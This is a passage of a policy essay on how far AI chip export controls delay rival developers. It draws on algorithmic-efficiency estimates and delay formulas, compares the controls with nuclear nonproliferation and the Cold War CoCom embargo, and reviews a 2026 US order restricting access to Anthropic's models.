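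*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the AI trends research organisation Epoch AI, reviews these estimates and settles on a tenfold fall in compute requirements each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Its author, who had worked on some of the estimates, acknowledges that one critic's correction could make the 2024 rate as much as nine times slower, and that better training data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

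| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Delay from a tenfold cut, *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others in 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–23 | 3 times | About 2 to 6 | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, best models | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 11 months |
| Epoch AI | All training, a judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 9 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–25 | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | 8 or 6 months |

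A developer short of chips is usually catching up, so MIRI's figures fit its case better. But those figures probably overstate how much such a developer gains. The analysis scores reasoning models at their highest effort and does not count the extra compute they use for each answer, which a developer with few chips must find every time someone uses the model. A *g* of about 10 is therefore reasonable and gives a delay of nine months. Epoch AI's interval gives 6 to 20 months. The uncertainty about *g* matters less than it seems, because the formula uses the logarithm of *g*. Raising *g* twentyfold, from 3 to 60, cuts the delay by less than two-thirds.

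### Methods that arrive late

The formula assumes that a new method reaches the denied developer immediately. Pilz and colleagues make the same assumption but point out that large developers employ many talented researchers and may keep their advances secret.

Suppose every method arrives a year late. With *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, the developer reaches a fixed capability about seven months later than it otherwise would:

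$$1 \times \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3 + \ln 2} \approx 0.61 \text{ years}$$

It would lose those seven months with or without chip controls, because that part of the gap between the two sides comes from secrecy about methods.

Copying a stronger model's outputs or downloading its published weights can be faster still. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who lack such routes.

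### Methods that work only at scale

A more serious problem for the formula is that some methods help much more when a developer has a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to account for an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made the small model only 7.9 times more efficient. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another tenfold gain, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

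The team explained this by the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based. They trained both at several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, but at a higher level it needed only a twenty-ninth. The advantage becomes very large when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute. They estimate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

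If this is right, a control can reduce *g* as well as compute, because it keeps the developer at a scale where new methods help less. The formula can then understate the delay. In an invented example, a developer needs ten times its present compute, and its compute doubles every year. Without the control, *g* is 6 and the developer gets there in 11 months. If the control cuts its compute tenfold and lowers *g* to 3, the developer takes 31 months. The delay is 20 months, whereas it would be 11 if *g* had stayed at 6.

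The effect is probably much weaker for large Chinese developers than for small groups. MIRI's post cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. A tenth of that would still exceed the roughly 10²³ operations at which Gundlach and colleagues expect large gains from the transformer. Their experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸, as Epoch AI points out, so the expected gains depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also provide little evidence about post-training or better data, which may work differently.

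### Whether a shortage of chips slows research

A denied developer could find its own methods instead of using other people's, but research needs compute too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the number of operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

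Many of the improvements took very little computation to develop. The experiments behind the original transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and ran on a single machine with eight chips of a type Nvidia sold in 2016. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 algorithmic innovations researchers could still have found under a strict compute limit. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably have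 enough hardware already.

The published record understates how much compute research needs, because it leaves out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successes, as well as later tests at larger scale and anything that closed developers kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Counting improvements also treats them all as equal, although a few produced most of the gains. This does not weaken Barnett's conclusion in the case of the transformer, the most valuable item on his list, because it falls well under both caps.

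By contrast, Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, expects hardware controls to slow progress but not stop it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which he worked on, separates methods that help at any scale from methods that help only with a lot of compute. Three methods that help at any scale, tested together on a small version of GPT-2, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson puts the gains from methods that need a lot of compute at 10 to 50 times or more, and argues that researchers also need a lot of compute to find these methods and confirm that they work.

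Josephson's main example is the transformer, but Barnett's figures show that its inventors needed only eight chips. Josephson's argument is stronger for confirming a method than for inventing it. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and a developer that can't run the large test has to guess. It can avoid much of this guesswork by watching which methods the leaders adopt, at least when they publish them. DeepSeek also found some methods itself. It had developed 5 of the 17 improvements that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, although that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

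Research on new methods also requires increasing computing power. In Barnett's data, the number of operations used to develop a new improvement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the hardware used grew by a factor of about 2.1. If that continued to 2028, a typical experiment would need about 1,000 H100s. That would exceed the November 2026 rule's limit on rented computing, but it is far fewer than several large Chinese firms have bought. A laboratory runs many experiments at once, so a shortage could still slow its work. Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese research on methods only slightly so far, and could slow it more by the end of the decade. Confidence in this conclusion is moderate at best, because much of the relevant research is secret.

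### Why the leader can stay ahead

Better methods help the leader too. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first made this argument about training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz and colleagues applied it to compute. A given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), but a given budget also buys higher performance (the performance effect). The developer with the largest budget is therefore usually the first to reach a new capability, and has advanced further by the time others can afford it.

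The equation from Ho and colleagues shows why the lead can last. If two developers have the same methods but one has ten times the compute, the difference in their capability is:

$$0.168 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.39 \text{ units}$$

The quality of the methods, *b*, cancels out, so faster progress in methods does not close the gap. On this scale, 0.39 units is about 70% of the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so the smaller developer reaches each level about eight months after the leader, as long as it has a tenth of the leader's compute. If the leader's compute grows faster than its rival's, as it often has, the gap widens.

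Whether a control succeeds therefore depends on its purpose. If the danger lies in a fixed capability, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon, a tenfold cut in compute delays it by less than about a year under most of these estimates. A limit set at a fixed amount of compute also weakens every year. At *g* = 10, a training run that needs all 750 H100s allowed under the November 2026 rule would need only 75 a year later. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering such limits, and that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

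If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, the same cut in its compute can help for as long as the cut lasts. Pilz and colleagues note that a small advantage can be worth a great deal when one side gains only by beating the other, as in high-speed trading. But a lead loses its value when further improvement stops being useful. For example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so extra compute could add little and smaller developers could catch up.

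MIT IDE (2026), a research initiative on the digital economy, expects a similar pattern more widely. In its researchers' models, each extra dollar spent on compute brings less improvement, and cheaply trained AI models gradually approach the best ones. The steady gap of 0.39 units rests instead on the assumption that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. This has roughly held for the AI models tested so far, but nobody knows how long it will last.

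A leader could use its better models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. This works only where defence is not much harder than attack. Pilz and colleagues suggest it might fail against toxic agents, because even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for an agent that someone developed with a weaker model.

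## Where the comparison between nuclear and chip controls holds and fails

Nuclear history is a good guide to how buyers get around chip controls, but a poor guide to how long the controls can delay them. Front companies, loopholes and reluctant allies appear in both fields. But a developer can copy a trained AI model, rent the chips to run it, and need less compute for the next one. None of this has an equivalent for highly enriched uranium (HEU). The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc is a closer precedent for chip controls on China.

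### The comparison as its advocates make it

The best-known version of the comparison is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to produce, and officials can count and track them, which they can't do with algorithms.

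They also argue that compute largely determines what an AI model can do, citing a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for models and their scores on standard tests. That figure may overstate the effect of compute, because newer models are usually built with better methods as well.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny chips mainly to terrorists and small pariah states. They rely on deterrence, another idea from nuclear strategy, to restrain the great powers. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a country that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage its training runs or attack its data centres. American policy since 2022 has instead aimed to deny chips to China, a great power. Someone could therefore accept most of their argument and still doubt the controls on China, although their own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore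 that diverts chips to China.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the safety rules of a new international AI agency. A country that broke the rules could regain access by complying.

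Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, thinks chips suit supplier controls better than nuclear goods do. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips are also only about 1 in 400,000 chips, so a ban on selling them could leave nearly all of the chip trade unaffected.

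He adds that his proposals would be much less compelling if significant algorithmic improvements reduced the importance of compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability probably falls about tenfold a year, which is a serious problem for any attempt to keep a particular ability out of reach. The decline matters less for his main purpose, regulating the largest training runs.

### Where the comparison holds

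Chip suppliers are as concentrated as Belfield claims. In the nuclear cases, complete plants were the hardest to replace, partly because so few companies could build them. EUV lithography machines are an even clearer case, because only ASML sells them. But chips have many possible sellers once they leave the factory, since any company that owns them can resell or rent them out.

Front companies work much as they did for Pakistan. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) compare today's controls with those of the Cold War. They cite American officials who say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company within days. Uncovering what it does may take years. Some Chinese firms on the Entity List have dissolved and started again under a new name.

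In both fields, companies can also redesign products to get around performance thresholds, and rule-makers are slower than the companies they regulate. The analyst Gregory Allen, whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, says that companies look for legal loopholes every day, while the American government has updated its rules about once a year.

Allies are reluctant for the same reason West Germany was in 1978. The chairman of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said his company could not recover from losing the Chinese market. The United States gave SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC waivers to keep supplying their own factories in China with controlled equipment below the most advanced level.

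Denial has also encouraged domestic production. SMIC already works around its lack of EUV machines, and Huawei is investing in a large research centre to develop its own lithography machines. An EUV machine is far more complicated than the inverters that Pakistan's engineers copied fairly quickly. South Africa's enrichment plant, which took about a decade, may be a better guide to how long a substitute could take.

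### Where the comparison fails

Some of the differences make chip controls weaker than nuclear ones, but a few make them stronger.

| Feature | Nuclear programmes | AI | Likely effect on the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | A fixed amount of fissile material for a first bomb | Capability rises with compute, and a fixed capability needs less each year | Shorter for a fixed capability |
| Copying | Impossible for HEU | Easy for anyone who has a model's parameters | Shorter |
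| Ageing | HEU stays usable for decades | Chips fall behind within a few years | Longer for a buyer chasing the leader |
| Main target | Mostly countries with weak or middling industry | China | Shorter |
| Buyers | Few for complete plants, many for dual-use parts | Mostly civilian | Shorter, because sellers lobby for exceptions |
| Inspection | IAEA safeguards | None for compute | Shorter |
| Tracking | Inspectors have to find and measure material | Chips could report their own location | Longer, if the technology works |

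The first difference changes what a partial shortage means. A government with half the fissile material it needs has no bomb. A developer with half its rival's compute has a slightly weaker model. With the equation from Ho and colleagues, in which the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, the difference is:

$$\frac{0.168 \times \ln 2}{0.55} \approx 0.21 \text{ years} \approx 2.5 \text{ months}$$

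Hendrycks and colleagues compare compute to fissile material, saying that more compute makes an AI model more capable, just as the amount of fissile material affects a weapon's yield. But the nuclear controls in these histories mattered because a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and AI capability in general has no minimum compute requirement. A particular dangerous ability might have one, though better methods would keep lowering it.

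Nuclear safeguards depend on accounting for material, which is less useful for AI models because they can be copied. If someone steals highly enriched uranium from a declared site, inspectors can find that some is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Developers therefore have to rely on computer security, which was poor when the advocates wrote. Belfield reported in 2024, citing the RAND Corporation, that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a capable government.

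Many developers give their models away in any case. Moonshot AI scheduled the release of Kimi K3's parameters for July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes another part of the British and American test of that model, in which it had to break into a simulated corporate network. The task had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

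A small group with bad intentions does not need to train a model if it can download one like that. Chip controls could still limit how many copies the group runs, but a few might be enough. This is a serious weakness in using chip controls against terrorists, which is mainly what Hendrycks and colleagues want them for. They also propose protecting models, but that cannot help once a developer has published one.

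Chip controls have an advantage over nuclear controls because chips become outdated. A country that has made highly enriched uranium can keep it despite later controls, as South Africa did. But a Chinese developer that wants to compete with the leaders has to keep buying new chips, which gives suppliers repeated chances to refuse. Belfield concludes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, which is true for a developer trying to match the leaders. For a developer aiming at a fixed level of capability, though, old chips become more useful each year because better methods let them do more.

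China is also a much stronger opponent than the countries in the nuclear cases. Union Carbide's engineers expected secrecy to delay the most industrialised countries least, and China is now one of them. Lind and Mastanduno note that it supplies 80% of the world's solar cell exports and 80% of its lithium-ion batteries, two industries in which it absorbed foreign technology and then overtook its competitors.

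However, industrial strength may help a country less in making advanced chips than it did in making centrifuges. Even the United States does not make advanced chips alone. Belfield estimates that the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

Civilian demand makes refusing sales expensive, and far more money is at stake with Nvidia's chips than with the inverters Britain sold to Pakistan. Governments also try to spare ordinary customers, which complicates the rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters from its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, as long as the exporter reports them.

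The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let civilian buyers take part in nuclear trade if they accepted inspections. Chip controls have offered China no comparable bargain. Belfield's agreement would offer one, but he admits that countries could complain, as they did about the treaty, that it divides the world into those that may have a technology and those that may not. China might object, and so might large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

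### Counting chips without inspectors

No international inspectors visit data centres to check who is using the chips. BIS (2026) said its rule on rented computing would stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls, but the rule depends mostly on paperwork. National Law Review explains that exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve this before going ahead. The rule also counts data centres that share workloads as one, which makes it harder to split a large order.

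Khan's suppliers used false end-user certificates to get electrical equipment out of Turkey, so records alone are unlikely to stop a determined buyer. A Chinese company could similarly rent chips through an intermediary whose ownership looks harmless. The rule forbids this, but it can be enforced only if someone detects the arrangement.

Large data centres are easier to find than centrifuge plants. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily spot an undeclared data centre, and they propose sealed cameras inside declared ones to show that the chips are still there. But a satellite image cannot show who is renting the chips or what they are training.

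Location checks have a similar limit. A chip can measure how long signals take to arrive from known points and so estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is precise enough to reveal that a chip meant for Malaysia is in China, but a location check cannot detect a Chinese customer using a chip that has stayed in Malaysia.

### How know-how travels

Centrifuge know-how spread slowly, through people and drawings, and the drawings were much less useful without the people, as Iran found. Chipmaking know-how seems to spread in a similar way. According to Lind and Mastanduno, a former ASML employee stole information about lithography and returned to China, much as Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs. Huawei has also hired many former employees of ASML and two American equipment makers, which suggests that it needs their experience as well as the drawings.

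AI methods spread more easily than nuclear know-how. Researchers publish many of them in papers, often with code, and a competent team elsewhere can test an idea within days or weeks if it has enough chips. Lind and Mastanduno point out that DeepSeek developed its R1 model using only young graduates of Chinese universities. It did not need someone who had learned the work abroad, as A. Q. Khan had, or help from a visiting German expert.

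Leading AI laboratories still keep secrets, and the most valuable are probably the parameters of their best models, their training data, their recent post-training methods and the results of large failed experiments. Outsiders can't say how much these are worth because the evidence is also secret.

Under the delay formula, keeping methods secret could delay a developer as much as restricting its chips. If compute requirements fall tenfold each year and a developer's compute doubles each year, receiving every method a year late delays it by about nine months, the same as a tenfold cut in compute. But few methods are likely to stay secret for a year once staff change jobs and competitors find the same ideas. A rival can also use distillation to learn from a model's answers, whereas no one could learn to build a centrifuge from a sample of enriched uranium.

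### A control on the model instead of the chip

The United States has tried to control AI models directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

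The reason for the order is disputed. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report had a single source, and the government had not published its letter.

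The controls did not last long. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. In a letter seen by Reuters and quoted by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

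The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls normally apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border or reach a foreigner, but Anthropic's models stayed on its own systems while customers sent questions and received answers. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis republished by Mondaq, BIS had said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that authority. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

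The closest nuclear parallel to cutting off access to an AI model is stopping the supply of reactor fuel. The United States could stop shipping fuel to South Africa at once because South Africa needed regular deliveries. Anthropic could similarly cut off its users within hours. But such a cut-off affects only customers who depend on the supplier. It cannot stop a rival from training its own model or recall a model whose parameters are already public.

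A cut-off also gives customers a reason to find another supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so repeated American cut-offs could push allies towards Chinese technology. When South Africa's supply of nuclear fuel was cut off, it responded partly by building a second enrichment plant.

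### CoCom as a closer precedent

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually included Japan and most of NATO, and lasted until 1994. Its lists covered computers, telecommunications systems and machine tools, which changed much faster than centrifuges did. CoCom aimed to preserve a technological lead over a superpower, as American officials now hope to do with China.

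Estimates of that lead vary widely. Lind and Mastanduno cite Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work and estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated, from documents supplied by a Soviet defector, that illicit Soviet purchases and theft had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates conflict for the 1970s, and the Pentagon had a reason to stress both the value of controls and the damage from leaks.

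Neither figure measures the delay caused by CoCom, because the Soviet Union would have lagged without it. Soviet factories had little reason to adopt new methods, because the change could make them miss their production quotas. Lind and Mastanduno think this weakness held the Soviet Union back more than the embargo did. Hymans makes a similar argument about badly managed nuclear programmes. Chinese companies do not share this Soviet weakness, so the same controls should delay them less.

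CoCom also weakened over time. Members asked for thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved. One government's leniency encouraged others. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine had refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but sold them after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. American analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarines had quieter propellers because of the sale.

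Lind and Mastanduno expect cooperation to be harder today than it was under CoCom. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. CoCom's decisions took effect for all members at once, but Washington now negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese firms stockpile equipment before the other governments act.

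Today's chokepoints, however, are much narrower than those of the Cold War. A Soviet buyer could choose between French and Japanese milling machines, but a Chinese buyer refused an EUV machine has no other supplier. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the United States and its allies control most of the technology, but say the same was true during the Cold War.

The reply is convincing for EUV machines but less so for chips, which buyers can smuggle or rent. Controls on EUV machines will therefore probably last longer than CoCom's did. Controls on chips are likely to need constant revision, as CoCom's lists did.

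### What advocates would do with the time

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff they describe between great powers to last for decades. They want governments to use it to agree on inspections, and think the threat of sabotage would give countries a reason to accept them. AI systems might eventually carry out some inspections by examining a rival's code on site and reporting only whether it followed the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to make more of its own chips, so that it depends less on Taiwan.

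Belfield sets out a longer sequence. Governments would first record who owns each advanced chip, using reports from as few as six large companies. They would then add random audits and require security features in the chips. Finally, they would refuse chips to countries outside the agreement. The United States and its allies could meanwhile develop the most advanced AI in a joint project. He expects this to take years or decades.

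The nuclear record suggests he is right about the pace of negotiations, which is a problem for the plan. The IAEA began work in 1957, and exporters took another 35 years to agree on a common dual-use list. Chip controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by only about four months, but they would have to preserve a lead through many generations of models while governments negotiated.

Progress on chips has also been slow. A legal requirement to track advanced chips was meant to be the easy first stage, but more than two years after Belfield wrote, and four years after the first broad controls, it was still only part of an American defence bill.

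The idea of using sabotage to encourage openness has a worse precedent, since Iraq became more secretive after Israel bombed Osirak. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a huge data centre is much harder to hide than Iraq's magnets were. That is true of the data centres used for the largest training runs, but a government that feared attack would have a strong reason to spread its chips among smaller sites and learn to train across them.

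Measures that need no treaty are better suited to a delay of months. During the June episode, the Commerce Department gave Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure five days before Fable 5 returned to the public. Five days is very little time to find and repair software flaws, but a government that listed such organisations in advance could give them months. In Libya, too, it helped that British intelligence already had a channel to Gaddafi's government when he became willing to talk.
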